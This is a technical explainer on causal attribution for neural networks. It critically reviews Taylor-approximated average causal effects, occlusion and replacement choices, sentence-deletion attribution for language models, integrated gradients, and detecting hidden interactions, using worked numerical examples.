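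1. Compute the mean of every input and the covariance of every pair of inputs from the training data. This step is needed only once.
2. Replace the mean of xᵢ by a, and call the resulting list of means μ.
3. Set every covariance that involves xᵢ to zero, including its variance, because a fixed input does not vary. Call the resulting matrix C.
4. Run the network on μ, and compute the matrix H of second derivatives of the output there (the Hessian).
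5. Combine them:

E[y | do(xᵢ = a)] ≈ f(μ) + ½ Σⱼ Σₖ Hⱼₖ Cⱼₖ

The slopes drop out because the other inputs' deviations from their means average to zero. The remaining covariances keep their observed values under the assumption that inputs may share causes but do not cause one another.

For f = ab and a = 3, the function has no curvature in b, so the formula gives f(3, 5) = 15, which is exact. For f = ab², the output at the means is 3 × 25 = 75. The second derivative with respect to b is 6 and the variance of b is 8.33, so the correction is ½ × 6 × 8.33 = 25, and the total of 100 is also exact. The formula is exact whenever the function is at most quadratic in the other inputs. For other functions, the error depends on how the function behaves away from the means and how widely the inputs vary.

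### The three-pass shortcut

Computing the Hessian takes about as many backward passes through the network as there are inputs. The formula needs only the weighted sum of its entries, however, and Chattopadhyay and colleagues found a cheaper way to get it. They split the covariance matrix into independent directions of variation (its eigenvectors), each scaled by the standard deviation of the data in that direction. For each scaled direction v, the curvature is approximately

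[f(μ + εv) + f(μ − εv) − 2f(μ)] / ε²

where ε is a tiny step, set to 10⁻⁶. Adding these values over all directions gives the double sum in the formula. The network evaluates μ in one pass, all the forward steps in a second and all the backward steps in a third.

For a network with four hidden layers trained on MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits, the shortcut reduced the time for one calculation from 3.04 seconds to 0.04. A plot of the shortcut's values against the exact second-order term shows almost perfect agreement, which confirms that the shortcut computes this term correctly. The plot doesn't show whether the Taylor formula is close to the true expectation, and none of the paper's experiments compares the formula with a direct average over rows.

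Two of the three passes are large batches, so the method's computational advantage over direct sampling is also smaller than it first appears. With one of the 784 pixels fixed, there are up to 783 directions and therefore up to 1,567 network evaluations. Evaluating the network on the same number of randomly chosen images would estimate the expected probability of a digit with a standard error of at most 0.013, without relying on an approximation. The step ε is also so small that dividing by ε² multiplies rounding errors by a trillion, so the calculation needs at least double-precision arithmetic.

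*Towards Learning and Explaining Indirect Causal Effects in Neural Networks* reuses the formula for networks with connected inputs and tries to speed it up further. One method stores means and covariances for the training examples in advance and looks up the nearest match. Another replaces the Hessian with products of first derivatives. The table gives the minutes needed on three sets of simulated flight recordings, without and with the stored statistics.

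| Second-order term | Parking brake | Wrong flap | Several brake faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Hessian | 64.5 / 21.5 | 69.3 / 25.5 | 176 / 73 |
| Three-pass shortcut | 20 / 0.13 | 41 / 20 | 91 / 25 |
| Products of first derivatives | 18.5 / 0.004 | 24 / 1 | 48.5 / 3 |

The fastest method in the table replaces the Hessian with products of first derivatives, which can be badly wrong here. These products are a standard substitute for the Hessian of a squared error, but the formula uses the Hessian of the output itself. For f = ab at a = 3, the slope with respect to b is 3, so the substitute for the second derivative is 9, although the true value is 0. The estimated expectation becomes 15 + ½ × 9 × 8.33 = 52.5 instead of 15. The error also grows with a, so subtracting the baseline does not remove it, and the average causal effect comes out at about −111 instead of −10.

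### Causal regressors

Chattopadhyay and colleagues apply the formula at evenly spaced values of the input and fit a polynomial, which they call a causal regressor, to the results. They choose the polynomial's order by Bayesian model selection, which penalizes unnecessary complexity. The baseline is the curve's average over the input's range, computed by integration. The curve also gives the expectation at any new setting of the input without another run of the network. For f = ab, the regressor for a is the straight line 5a.

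The paper's formal definition subtracts the baseline from the expectation, but a later sentence reverses the subtraction, which would turn an effect of −10 into +10. Users of the method should follow the formal definition.

The Bayesian fit also provides a variance at each point. Chattopadhyay and colleagues interpret it as the model's confidence in its decision and recommend computing more points where it is high. The variance is a sound guide to where more points are needed, but it is doubtful as a measure of the model's confidence because it describes how well a polynomial fits the computed points. If the Taylor formula is wrong by the same amount everywhere, the points can still lie on a smooth curve, and the variance will be small. A polynomial may also fit badly if the network's output jumps at a threshold, and the paper mentions splines as an alternative for such cases.

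### Networks made of straight pieces

The derivation assumes smooth activation functions, but many networks use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(0, z), whose graph is two straight lines that meet at a kink. *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation* (2019) explains that the raw class scores of a ReLU network are linear functions of the input around almost any given input. The second-order term is then zero, and the Taylor formula reduces to f(μ), the output for the average input.

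The formula can give the wrong expectation, as in this example, which is not from the paper. Let f(a, b) = max(0, a + b), where b is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and set a to 0.5. The outputs are 1.5 and 0, so the true expectation is 0.75. The mean of b is 0 and the curvature at (0.5, 0) is zero, so the formula gives 0.5.

| Setting of a | True expectation | Taylor formula |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 0 |
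| −0.2 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Raising a from −1 to −0.2 raises the true expectation by 0.4, but the formula gives the same estimate for both values. Subtracting a baseline doesn't correct this error, because it changes both estimates by the same amount.

The three-pass shortcut fails in the same way, since a step of 10⁻⁶ almost never crosses a kink. When it does cross one, the estimate is worse. At a = 0, the average input lies exactly on the kink, and the shortcut estimates an expectation of 500,000 when the true value is 0.5.

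The underlying difficulty, as *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes, is that the Hessian of a ReLU network is not well defined. The paper replaces it with a generalised version that makes sense only inside an integral. In the example, all the curvature is at the kink. A derivative at a single point misses this curvature, but an average over b includes it because b moves the input across the kink.

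Classifiers often end with a softmax, a smooth function that turns raw scores into probabilities and restores some curvature. According to *TASTE* (2026), a paper on detecting unfamiliar inputs, the softmax is such a network's only source of curvature. A network without a smooth output, such as one that predicts a quantity, has no curvature.

The softmax only partly solves the problem, because the formula still uses the slopes at the average input. Suppose a classifier has two classes with scores max(0, a + b) and 0, and b is again +1 or −1. With a set to −0.5, the probability of the first class is 0.62 when b = 1 and 0.50 when b = −1, so the expectation is 0.56. At the average input, the first score and its slope are both 0, so the formula gives 0.50.

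Direct sampling avoids these problems. An analyst who uses the formula because it is faster should at least check it against a direct average at a few settings.

### Recurrent networks

A recurrent network processes a sequence one step at a time and carries information forward from earlier steps. If its outputs are not fed back as inputs, Chattopadhyay and colleagues unfold it into one long feedforward network, with a separate set of inputs for each step, and apply the same method. If each output serves as the next input, setting an input at one step changes the inputs at later steps, so the means and covariances from the training data no longer apply.

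They therefore take every training sequence up to the chosen step, set the input to a, and let the network generate the rest. They then calculate new means and covariances from the generated sequences for the Taylor formula. This requires running the network on all n sequences for every setting, which removes the main reason for using the formula. Running each sequence one step further would produce the outputs, and their average would be the interventional expectation without approximation.

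To reduce computation, the method also limits how far back the calculation goes. For each sequence, it finds the longest delay at which the matrix of first derivatives of the current outputs with respect to the inputs at the earlier step has a non-zero determinant. The average of these delays is the cut-off. This rule can discard real effects. If two outputs both depend on the first of two earlier inputs and neither depends on the second, the determinant is zero even though the first input has an effect.

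### What the method found in practice

Chattopadhyay and colleagues tested their method on four kinds of data. The first was the Iris dataset, which contains petal and sepal measurements from three species of flower. They trained a three-layer ReLU network and plotted a causal regressor for each measurement and species. Small petals had positive effects on the score for *Iris setosa*, medium petals on *versicolor* and large petals on *virginica*. A decision tree trained on the same data split the species at similar petal widths.

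The agreement between the curves and the tree makes the curves plausible, but the tree shows what separates the species in the data and gives little evidence about the network's interventional expectations. The network also violates the smoothness assumption, and the paper does not specify whether the network ends with a softmax. A direct check would have been easy, because the Iris data contain only 150 flowers.

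The second test used artificial sequences of 10 to 15 numbers. The first three numbers were close to 1 in one class and close to −1 in the other. The remaining numbers were close to 0 in both classes. A recurrent network with a single hidden neuron, a gated recurrent unit (GRU), learned to classify the sequences with 98.94% accuracy. Chattopadhyay and colleagues compared their scores with those of integrated gradients, a method by Sundararajan and colleagues that averages gradients along a path from a baseline to the input. They then replaced each of the first three numbers in turn with random noise around 0 and counted how many of a million predictions changed.

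| | First number | Second number | Third number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average causal effect | 0.48 | 0.72 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.51 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Changed predictions per million | 1,956 | 9 | 0 |
| Average test error (0.01059 with no replacement) | 0.01068 | 0.01072 | 0.01059 |

The network apparently ignores the third number, even though that number helps to define the class. Replacing it changed no predictions and left the error the same to five decimal places. The average causal effect's score of 0 was therefore correct, unlike the nonzero score from integrated gradients.

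The average causal effect ranks the second number above the first, but replacing the first with noise changed 217 times as many predictions. Integrated gradients also ranks the first number higher. However, the test error rose slightly more when noise replaced the second number, which supports the average causal effect's ranking. (This error is presumably a continuous measure, because nine changed predictions in a million could not raise an error rate by so much.) The experiment therefore supports the zero for the third number but does not settle which of the other two matters more.

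Replacing one number at a time is also a weak test when three numbers carry the same information, because the network can still make the same prediction from the other two. Another problem is that the Taylor formula expands the network around a sequence that never occurs in the data, since the first three numbers average about 0 over the two classes.

For the third test, they trained a recurrent network on NASA flight recordings to predict each flight's trajectory. The cut-off rule gave a delay of about 20 seconds. For a flight in which the pilot could not brake in time on a slippery runway, they scored each input's effect on sideways acceleration 60 seconds after touchdown. Sideways and forward acceleration, pitch and roll had strong effects over the preceding seven seconds, which matched the flight recorder's report. A normal flight showed no such pattern, and integrated gradients distinguished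 the two flights less clearly. This illustrates the method more than it tests it, because they compared only two flights, by eye, and nobody knows the correct scores.

The fourth test provides better evidence because part of the answer was known in advance. The researchers trained a variational autoencoder, a network that generates images from a short list of hidden variables, to draw MNIST digits. Ten of the variables specified the digit, and ten others could represent style. They then computed the effect of each variable on each pixel. As expected, switching on the variable for a digit had positive effects on the pixels where that digit appears. One style variable controlled rotation and another controlled size, while the other style variables had no visible effect. Images generated with different settings of these variables confirmed the pattern.

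In this case Chattopadhyay and colleagues knew the distribution of the variables, so they drew random values and averaged the network's outputs. Because the clearest success in the paper comes from direct sampling, it is not evidence of how accurate the Taylor formula is.

### Training a network towards chosen effects

An average causal effect is a function of the network's weights, so training can also push it toward particular values. *Contrastive ACE* does this to help image classifiers work on unfamiliar kinds of image, such as sketches when the training images were photographs. Its premise is that features should influence the label in the same way whatever the style of the image.

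An encoder first turns each image into a list of features, and a linear classifier turns the features into a label. For each image, the method computes the average causal effect of setting each feature to the value it has in that image. The list of these effects is the image's ACE vector, c. During training, the method compares the image with a random image of the same class (c⁺) and a random image of another class (c⁻), and adds a penalty to the usual loss:

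max{distance(c, c⁺) − distance(c, c⁻) + 0.05, 0}

The distance is the sum of the absolute differences between two vectors. The penalty is zero when the image of the same class is closer than the other image by at least 0.05.

| Test data | Ordinary training | Contrastive ACE | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated digits | 98.1% | 98.5% | 98.2% |
| Photographs from four collections | 77.8% | 78.1% | 80.2% |
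| Photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches | 87.2% | 87.3% | 87.2% |

The gains over ordinary training are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1 percentage points, based on two runs per data set. For individual image styles, the reported variation was as large as 1.3 points, so the last two gains could easily be due to chance.

It is also unclear whether the average causal effect (ACE) contributes anything special. For a linear classifier, a feature's effect on a raw class score is its weight times the difference between its value and the midpoint of its range. When we compare two images on the same class score, the midpoint cancels, so the distance between their ACE vectors is a weighted distance between their features. With this classifier, the paper's method is therefore nearly the same as aligning features, although the paper presents it as an alternative.

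Kancheti, Reddy and colleagues (2021), in *Matching Learned Causal Effects of Neural Networks with Domain Priors*, train networks to match what an expert already believes about an effect. A lender may require that race has no direct effect on a decision, or a doctor may know that a drug's effect is U-shaped. Their method, CREDO, adds a penalty to the training loss whenever the network's slopes differ from the expert's by more than a small margin. This works because the baseline is a constant, so the slope of the average causal effect at *a* equals the average slope of the network's output with the input set to *a*. If the expert knows only the general shape of the effect, CREDO searches for the version of that shape that gives the highest accuracy on held-out data.

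They measured success as the root-mean-square error between the network's effect curve and the intended one:

| Data and input | Intended effect | Error, ordinary training | Error, CREDO | Accuracy, ordinary → CREDO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending, "African American" | none | 0.055 | 0.016 | 67.9% → 67.1% |
| Income, gender | none | 0.321 | 0.005 | 80.7% → 81.2% |
| Boston house prices, number of rooms | increasing | 0.994 | 0.036 | 88.2% → 85.3% |
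| Simulated grape yield, acidity | decreasing | 0.600 | 0.064 | 83.0% → 82.6% |

The effects moved much closer to their targets, and accuracy usually fell only slightly, although the house-price model lost almost three points. Training took about 12% longer on the house-price data and 8% longer on data about cars' fuel economy. Kancheti and colleagues measured the effects with the Taylor formula, so any errors in the formula carry over to the measured effects.

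CREDO's penalty is stricter than its stated aim, because it compares slopes example by example before averaging. For f = ab, the average slope with respect to a is 5, so an expert who specified a slope of 5 would be right about the average causal effect. But the slope in each example is b, which differs from 5 by 2.5 on average, so the penalty would push the network to make a's effect the same in every example. This strictness is useful when the intended effect is zero, because positive and negative effects cannot cancel, but it removes real variation when an effect differs between examples.

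The method also enforces false beliefs. On medical-expenditure data, ordinary training gave 86.3% accuracy, and requiring race to have no effect gave 86.0%. Requiring a strong positive effect of race, with a slope of 3, still gave 83.4%. In a simulation with a true slope of 2, Kancheti and colleagues got the highest accuracy, 87.6%, when they specified 2, but every slope they tried between 1 and 3 gave at least 86.3%. These differences are small, so accuracy on held-out data is a poor guide to whether the specified effect is correct. They leave checking an expert's belief to future work.

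## Computing an individual causal effect

To compute an individual causal effect, the analyst runs the network on one example, replaces the value of one feature while keeping the others fixed, runs the network again, and records the difference in the output. Scoring k features takes k + 1 runs, because the run on the original example is used for every feature. An image of 784 pixels needs 785 runs, compared with about 16 million for the average-effect curves described earlier.

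Most published scores subtract the new output from the original, so a feature that supports the output gets a positive score. If replacing a feature lowers the probability of "dog" from 0.9 to 0.6, the score is 0.3 and the individual causal effect of the replacement is −0.3.

The score also depends on which output the analyst records. A fall in probability from 0.999 to 0.99 is a change of only 0.009, although it makes an error ten times as likely. On the log-odds scale, the same change is a drop from 6.9 to 4.6.

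### Occluding parts of an image

Occlusion means covering part of an image and rerunning the network. Covering one pixel rarely changes the prediction, because its neighbours carry nearly the same information, so analysts usually cover a patch. A 224 × 224 pixel image contains 196 non-overlapping patches of 16 × 16 pixels, and scoring them all takes 197 runs, including one on the uncovered image. A map of the drops in the network's output shows which patches the prediction depends on. Patch size affects the result, because a large patch may hide a whole object, while a small one may hide only a detail the network can do without.

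The analyst also has to choose what to fill the patch with. Many image networks are convolutional, meaning they slide small filters across the image and need a value at every pixel. Common choices are black, the mean colour, a blurred copy of the patch, random noise, and pixels sampled from elsewhere. The result is the exact effect of switching to the chosen filling. It is harder to interpret as the effect of *removing* the patch, because the network may respond to the filling itself, especially if it makes the image unrealistic.

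### How far the replacement moves the scores

The choice of replacement can reverse a ranking even in a linear function. Let f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + 3x₂, take the example (10, 2), and suppose the inputs have means 9 and 1.

| Replacement | Change in output from replacing x₁ | Change in output from replacing x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | −10 | −6 |
| Mean | −1 | −3 |
| Original value plus uniform noise between 0 and 1 (average change) | +0.5 | +1.5 |

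With zero as the replacement, x₁ matters more. With the mean or added noise, x₂ does.

A common test of attribution methods replaces the highest-scoring pixels first and records how quickly the output falls. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) prove that, for linear models, the scores that do best on this test are the weights times the input values when pixels are replaced with zero, and the weights alone when noise is added. They also ran the test on ResNet50, a convolutional network, with over 15 attribution methods and more than 2,000 photographs. The ranking of the methods changed considerably depending on what replaced the pixels.

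Replacing a feature with its mean can also give a different result from replacing it with a sampled value. Suppose that x is +1 or −1 with equal probability and f = x². Replacing x = 1 with its mean, 0, which x never takes, lowers the output from 1 to 0. Replacing it with a value sampled from the data never changes the output, because f is 1 for both possible values.

In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) measured how much the choice of fill colour matters for real images. They used LIME, which blanks out many random combinations of patches, fits a linear model to the resulting outputs, and scores each patch by its weight in that model. They computed LIME scores for a ResNet-50 with eight fill colours and compared the top-ranked patches for all 28 pairs of colours. The rankings agreed little better than random ones would.

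When Jain and colleagues blacked out random patches of an image, the network's predictions shifted towards classes such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton", apparently because it was responding to the pattern of blank squares. Once they had covered a quarter of the image, the predictions had little to do with its contents. LIME covers many patches at once, so these results may overstate the problem for a method that covers one patch at a time.

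A vision transformer processes an image as a set of patches, so the analyst can drop a patch without replacing it. The scores therefore cannot depend on a fill colour. They could still be wrong, but Jain and colleagues found that removing the patches with the highest LIME scores changed the transformer's predictions faster than removing patches at random. For the ResNet, the LIME ranking did no better than a random one.

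Vision transformers have the same problem if the analyst blacks out patches instead of dropping them. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) describe a transformer that correctly predicted "tumor" for a brain scan, but changed its prediction to "healthy" when irrelevant patches were blacked out, even though the tumour was still visible. Across medical images, text and tables, they found that changing what replaced the removed features gave inconsistent results. Using a model's built-in support for missing values made the distortion worse on two of the three tabular datasets.

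Their own remedy leaves the network unchanged and adjusts its raw class scores with a linear transformation, which has only six parameters when there are two classes. They fit it so that the corrected prediction for a partly blanked input matches the network's original prediction for the full input. This takes little computation, and it often reduced the distortion more than retraining the network did. However, the resulting scores describe the corrected model, not the original network. Matching the original prediction is also questionable when the blank patches cover the tumour itself, because a change in the prediction would then be a real effect.

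A control region can correct for the effect of substitution without changing the model. *Ablation-Corrected Evaluation of Attribution Maps in Echocardiographic Ejection-Fraction Models* (2026) studies networks that estimate, from ultrasound video, how much of its blood the heart pumps out with each beat. Black areas carry information in ultrasound images, so instead of blacking out the heart chamber, the researchers filled it with pixels sampled from elsewhere in the scan. They then filled a control region of equal size outside the chamber in the same way, and subtracted the absolute change this caused in the estimate from the absolute change caused by filling the chamber. If filling the chamber moved an estimate from 55% to 48% and filling the control region moved it from 55% to 53%, the corrected score would be 7 − 2 = 5 percentage points. The control removes the effect of substitution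 only to the extent that the network responds similarly to the filling in both places.

Picard and colleagues tried to find a replacement that removes information without producing an unusual image. They measured removal by the fall in the network's raw class scores, and unusualness by the altered image's distance from its nearest neighbour in the network's internal representation. None of the existing replacements they tested did well on both measures. With most of them, the network confidently predicted a class even when the replacement filled the whole image. They propose generating an image for each network that brings the activations in its second-to-last layer close to zero. This improved the trade-off but requires access to the network's internals.

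Some differences between replacements are within the margin of error. In *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026), a study of networks that detect AI-generated images, switching from blur to the mean colour changed the ranking of attribution methods, even on the same 120 images. But nearly all the differences between methods were too uncertain to establish any ranking.

An analyst can address much of this problem by reporting which replacement they used and repeating the calculation with at least one other. If a patch scores highly whether it is replaced with black, blurred or sampled pixels, its score is probably not due to the replacement.

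### Removing or replacing text

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. A token, unlike a pixel, can be deleted, although this moves all the later tokens forward and may leave an ungrammatical sentence. For a model that writes a response, a convenient output to measure is the log-probability of its original response. If deleting a sentence from the prompt lowers the response's probability from 0.2 to 0.05, the sentence's score is log(0.2/0.05) = 1.39.

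Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, computed this score for every sentence or paragraph in the documents that a model used to answer a question. Their main target was the version of Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, running on servers with four A100 graphics processors. A document with 100 sentences needs 101 runs, which can cost far more than writing the answer. They reduced the cost in three ways:

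- **Reusing calculations.** Deleting the 50th sentence does not affect the model's calculations for the first 49, so the program stores and reuses them. This made the process 1.6 times as fast in practice and left the scores almost unchanged.
- **Starting with paragraphs.** The program first deletes whole paragraphs and then tests only the sentences in the highest-scoring ones. With ten paragraphs of ten sentences each, keeping two paragraphs requires 30 deletions instead of 100, and the last 20 use a much shorter text. A paragraph's score had a correlation of 0.97 with the sum of its sentences' scores.
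- **Using a smaller model.** The smaller model scores the same response in place of the large one. Its scores had a correlation of 0.94 with those of the large model when it had 8 billion parameters, and 0.88 when it had 1 billion.

Combining these techniques made the calculation more than 300 times as fast but somewhat less accurate. The smaller model's scores are exact effects on that model but only estimates for the large one. Liu and colleagues therefore also tested using the smaller model to shortlist passages for the large model to score. A shortlist of ten passages from the 8-billion-parameter model included 85% of the passages that stood out in the large model's own scores.

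Replacing text keeps the prompt the same length, but requires choosing what to insert. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) compares several existing methods. One replaces a sentence with end-of-text markers and records the drop in the response's log-probability. Another makes the same replacement but measures how much the model's predictions change across its whole vocabulary. This detects any change in the predictions, but does not show whether the sentence made the actual response more or less likely. A third method uses a smaller language model to generate replacement words that fit the context. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) describes a version that tries several plausible alternatives for each token. This version measures the effect of using one word instead of another likely one, which may be small even if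 the sentence would not work without any word there.

All these calculations require access to the model's probabilities. Someone who can only read a model's answers faces another difficulty, because the answers vary by chance even when the prompt stays the same. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, therefore compare two sets of answers:

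1. Generate several answers to the original prompt.
2. Replace one token with a token of similar meaning and generate several more answers.
3. Convert every answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
4. Compare the differences between the two sets with the differences within each set.
5. Repeat with other similar tokens and average the results.

In one example from Rauba and colleagues, a request for legal advice, the answers were sensitive to the person's name, which should have been irrelevant. The method requires a lot of computation. With 50 tokens, five replacements for each and 20 answers per replacement, the model must generate 5,000 answers in addition to those for the original prompt. The method also gives each token a p-value by averaging the p-values for its replacements, but an average of p-values is not itself a valid p-value, so this figure is only a rough guide.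 Rauba and colleagues illustrate the method and test its settings, but they do not compare it with other methods.

Models that accept both text and images need two kinds of replacement. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) changed the pixels of an image and passed the new image through the whole model, but replaced the words of a question with padding tokens, which normally fill empty space. It used these replacements to test token rankings from other methods. To save time, it divided the ranked tokens into at most 20 groups and replaced one more group at each step, so each test took no more than 21 runs. It kept the model's written reasoning fixed, so the results show how well the altered input supports the original reasoning, but not whether the model would have reasoned differently.

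### The gradient as a very small replacement

The replacement can also be a value very close to the original. As Chattopadhyay and colleagues point out, the individual causal effect of a tiny step, divided by the size of the step, approaches the gradient. For f = a² at a = 3:

| Step ε | Change in output | Change divided by ε |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 7 |
| 0.1 | 0.61 | 6.1 |
| 0.01 | 0.0601 | 6.01 |

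The last column approaches 6, the gradient. The gradient is a rate of change per unit of input, so it is not directly comparable to the effect of a full replacement.

The main advantage of using gradients is speed, since one forward pass and one backward pass through the network give the gradients for all the inputs, however many there are. Gradients also measure the effect of tiny changes, which avoids having to replace parts of the input with blank patches or odd words. A common variant multiplies each gradient by the input's value to estimate the effect of resetting that input to zero. The estimate is exact if the output changes linearly as the input goes to zero.

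Gradient methods are still used for large language models. In *Jacobian Scopes*, Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) developed several that score tokens by their influence on different aspects of a prediction, such as the model's uncertainty. They tested these methods by removing tokens from the inputs of six language models on two data sets. Two of the new methods significantly outperformed established gradient methods in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and data set.

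A gradient describes only the immediate surroundings of the example, which can be misleading when the output has levelled off. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate this with the function

f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x)

The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, but resetting x to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0. This problem, called saturation, is common in classifiers because a probability close to 1 can hardly rise any further.

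Chattopadhyay and colleagues extend the criticism to small perturbations, which can also stay within a flat region. The criticism does not apply to every replacement. In this example, replacing 2 with 1.5 gives a score of 0, but replacing it with 0 gives a score of 1.

### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues designed integrated gradients to avoid this problem. For an example x and a baseline x′, the score of input i is

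(xᵢ − xᵢ′) × the average of ∂f/∂xᵢ along the straight line from x′ to x

In the saturated example, the path runs from 0 to 2. The gradient is 1 on the first half and 0 on the second, so its average is 0.5 and the score is 2 × 0.5 = 1. This matches the effect of resetting x to 0.

With several inputs, all of them move along the path together, and their scores add up to f(x) − f(x′). This is because each small step changes the output by the sum of each input's gradient times its movement. An input's score is the total of its products over all the steps, so adding the scores of all the inputs gives the total change in the output.

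In practice, a program averages the gradient at evenly spaced points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually brought the sum within 5% of the correct total, although a translation network needed between 100 and 1,000. They recommend checking the sum and adding points if it is too far off.

The method still depends on a baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend one that carries no signal and gives a network output close to zero, such as the black image mentioned earlier or, for text, zeros in place of the numbers that represent each word. The formula multiplies by xᵢ − xᵢ′, so with a black baseline a black pixel gets a score of 0 even if the network relies on that pixel being black. Occlusion with black patches has the same limitation.

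In one application, the scores revealed a flaw in a network that predicted the activity of molecules. Several atoms in the same molecule received identical scores even though they had different neighbours. This happened because the network did not fully combine its information about atoms with that about bonds.

Integrated gradients can give an input a score of 0 even when resetting that input would change the output. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the function f = min(x₁, x₂) with a baseline of (0, 0) and the example (1, 3). Along the straight path from the baseline to the example, x₁ is always the smaller input, so it gets the full score of 1 and x₂ gets 0. But resetting x₂ to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0, just as resetting x₁ would. Shapley values give each input 1/2. Sundararajan and colleagues regard the choice between these two ways of dividing the score as somewhat subjective.

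### Do the other inputs bias the score?

Chattopadhyay and colleagues argue that the values of the other inputs bias integrated gradients, which they consider the best of the earlier methods. To illustrate this, they take f = ab with the baseline (2, 2), where the output is 4, and compare two examples in which a is 3 and only b differs.

| | Example (3, 5) | Example (3, 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 15 | 300 |
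| Change from the baseline | 11 | 296 |
| Drop from resetting a to 2 | 5 | 100 |
| Drop from resetting b to 2 | 9 | 294 |
| Sum of the two drops | 14 | 394 |
| Integrated gradients, a | 3.5 | 51 |
| Integrated gradients, b | 7.5 | 245 |

The published scores are slightly lower (3.4985 and 7.4985 for the first example). The approximation gives these scores with 1,000 points if it includes the start of the path but not the end.

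The two drops add up to more than the actual change because they count the interaction twice. We can write the change from the baseline as

ab − 4 = 2(a − 2) + 2(b − 2) + (a − 2)(b − 2)

At (3, 5), the three terms are 2, 6 and 3. Resetting a removes the first and third terms, which lowers the output by 5. Resetting b removes the second and third, which lowers it by 9. Both drops include the interaction of 3, so they add up to 14, while the three terms add up to 11. Integrated gradients gives half of the interaction to each input, which makes 2 + 1.5 = 3.5 for a and 6 + 1.5 = 7.5 for b. At (3, 100), the interaction is 98, and each input receives 49 of it.

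Chattopadhyay and colleagues object that a's score rises from 3.5 to 51 even though a has the same value and baseline in both examples. Because the function treats its two inputs alike, they say that a and b have equal causal strength. They attribute the entire change in the output to b. They recommend averaging over the other inputs, so that a = 3 gets the same score in every example.

They are right that b accounts for the whole change between the two examples, from 15 to 300. But the scores measure changes from the baseline (2, 2), and a also differs from its value there. With (3, 5) as the baseline for (3, 100), integrated gradients gives 0 to a and 285 to b, as they want.

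The effect of a depends on b. Running the function twice for each example shows that changing a from 2 to 3 raises the output by 5 when b is 5 and by 100 when b is 100. Any method that reports the same effect for both examples is wrong about at least one.

The average effect of switching a from 2 to 3 also depends on b, because it equals the mean of b. If half the population has b = 5 and half has b = 100, the average effect is 52.5, which is not the effect in any example.

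The effect of this switch, computed in a randomly chosen example, is exact for that example. It is also an unbiased estimate of the average effect, meaning that it is correct on average, but it is very imprecise because it comes from a single example. The figure of 51 from integrated gradients is a share of the total change of 296, not an individual or average effect of the switch.

In their other example, the point (5, 1000), Chattopadhyay and colleagues say that the second input "has a stronger contribution" than the first. Whether it does depends on the baseline. With a baseline of (0, 0), resetting either input lowers the output by 5,000, and integrated gradients gives each input 2,500. With a baseline of (2, 2), resetting the first input lowers the output by 3,000, and resetting the second lowers it by 4,990.

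The average effect describes the network in general, and should preferably be reported with the range of individual effects (5 to 100 for the switch of a from 2 to 3). Someone deciding whether to change a in the record (3, 100) needs the individual effect, because the output for that record will fall by 100 whatever the effect in other records.

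## Finding interactions that the scores hide

Several earlier examples had an average effect of zero because positive and negative individual effects cancelled. The clearest case is exclusive-or, a function of two bits that equals 1 when the bits differ and 0 otherwise. Suppose the bits are independent and each is equally likely to be 0 or 1.

| x₂ | Output with x₁ set to 0 | Output with x₁ set to 1 | Individual causal effect |
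|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Mean | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

For exclusive-or, the average causal effect of x₁ is 0, although switching x₁ changes the output in every example. The mean absolute individual effect, which ignores the signs, is 1. The same is true of x₂, so the list of average effects is identical to the list for a constant function. Changing the baseline leaves these averages at 0, because the interventional expectation is 1/2 at both settings of each input.

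Effects can also cancel when inputs are continuous. In the earlier example f = ab, this happens if b is uniform between −5 and 5 instead of between 0 and 10. Raising a from 2 to 3 changes the output by b, so moving the range of b reduces the mean effect from 5 to 0 but leaves the standard deviation at 2.89. With the new range, the average output is 0 at every setting of a, so the whole curve of average effects is flat.

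Effects can partly cancel without the coincidence that exact cancellation requires. If b were spread evenly from −4 to 6, raising a would lower the output in 40% of examples, but the average effect would be 1, which suggests that raising a increases the output slightly.

### Reporting the spread of individual effects

The simplest check is to apply the same switch to every example and report the spread of the individual effects along with their mean. Computing the average directly already requires running the network on every example at both settings, so the check needs no extra runs. The standard deviation is a convenient measure of spread, and the share of examples with a negative effect is easy to explain.

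The spread reveals interactions because an additive function has none. If x does not interact with the other inputs r, the function has the form f(x, r) = g(x) + h(r). The effect of switching x from a to a′ is then

g(a′) + h(r) − g(a) − h(r) = g(a′) − g(a)

This does not depend on r, so the effect is the same for every example and its standard deviation is 0. If the standard deviation is not 0, x must interact with something in r.

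The absence of spread proves less than its presence, because other switches of the same feature might have effects that vary. For f = a²b, switching a from −1 to 1 changes nothing in any example, but switching it from 0 to 1 changes the output by b, which can differ between examples. If every switch of a feature x from a fixed starting value has the same effect in all the examples, the function is additive in x over those examples.

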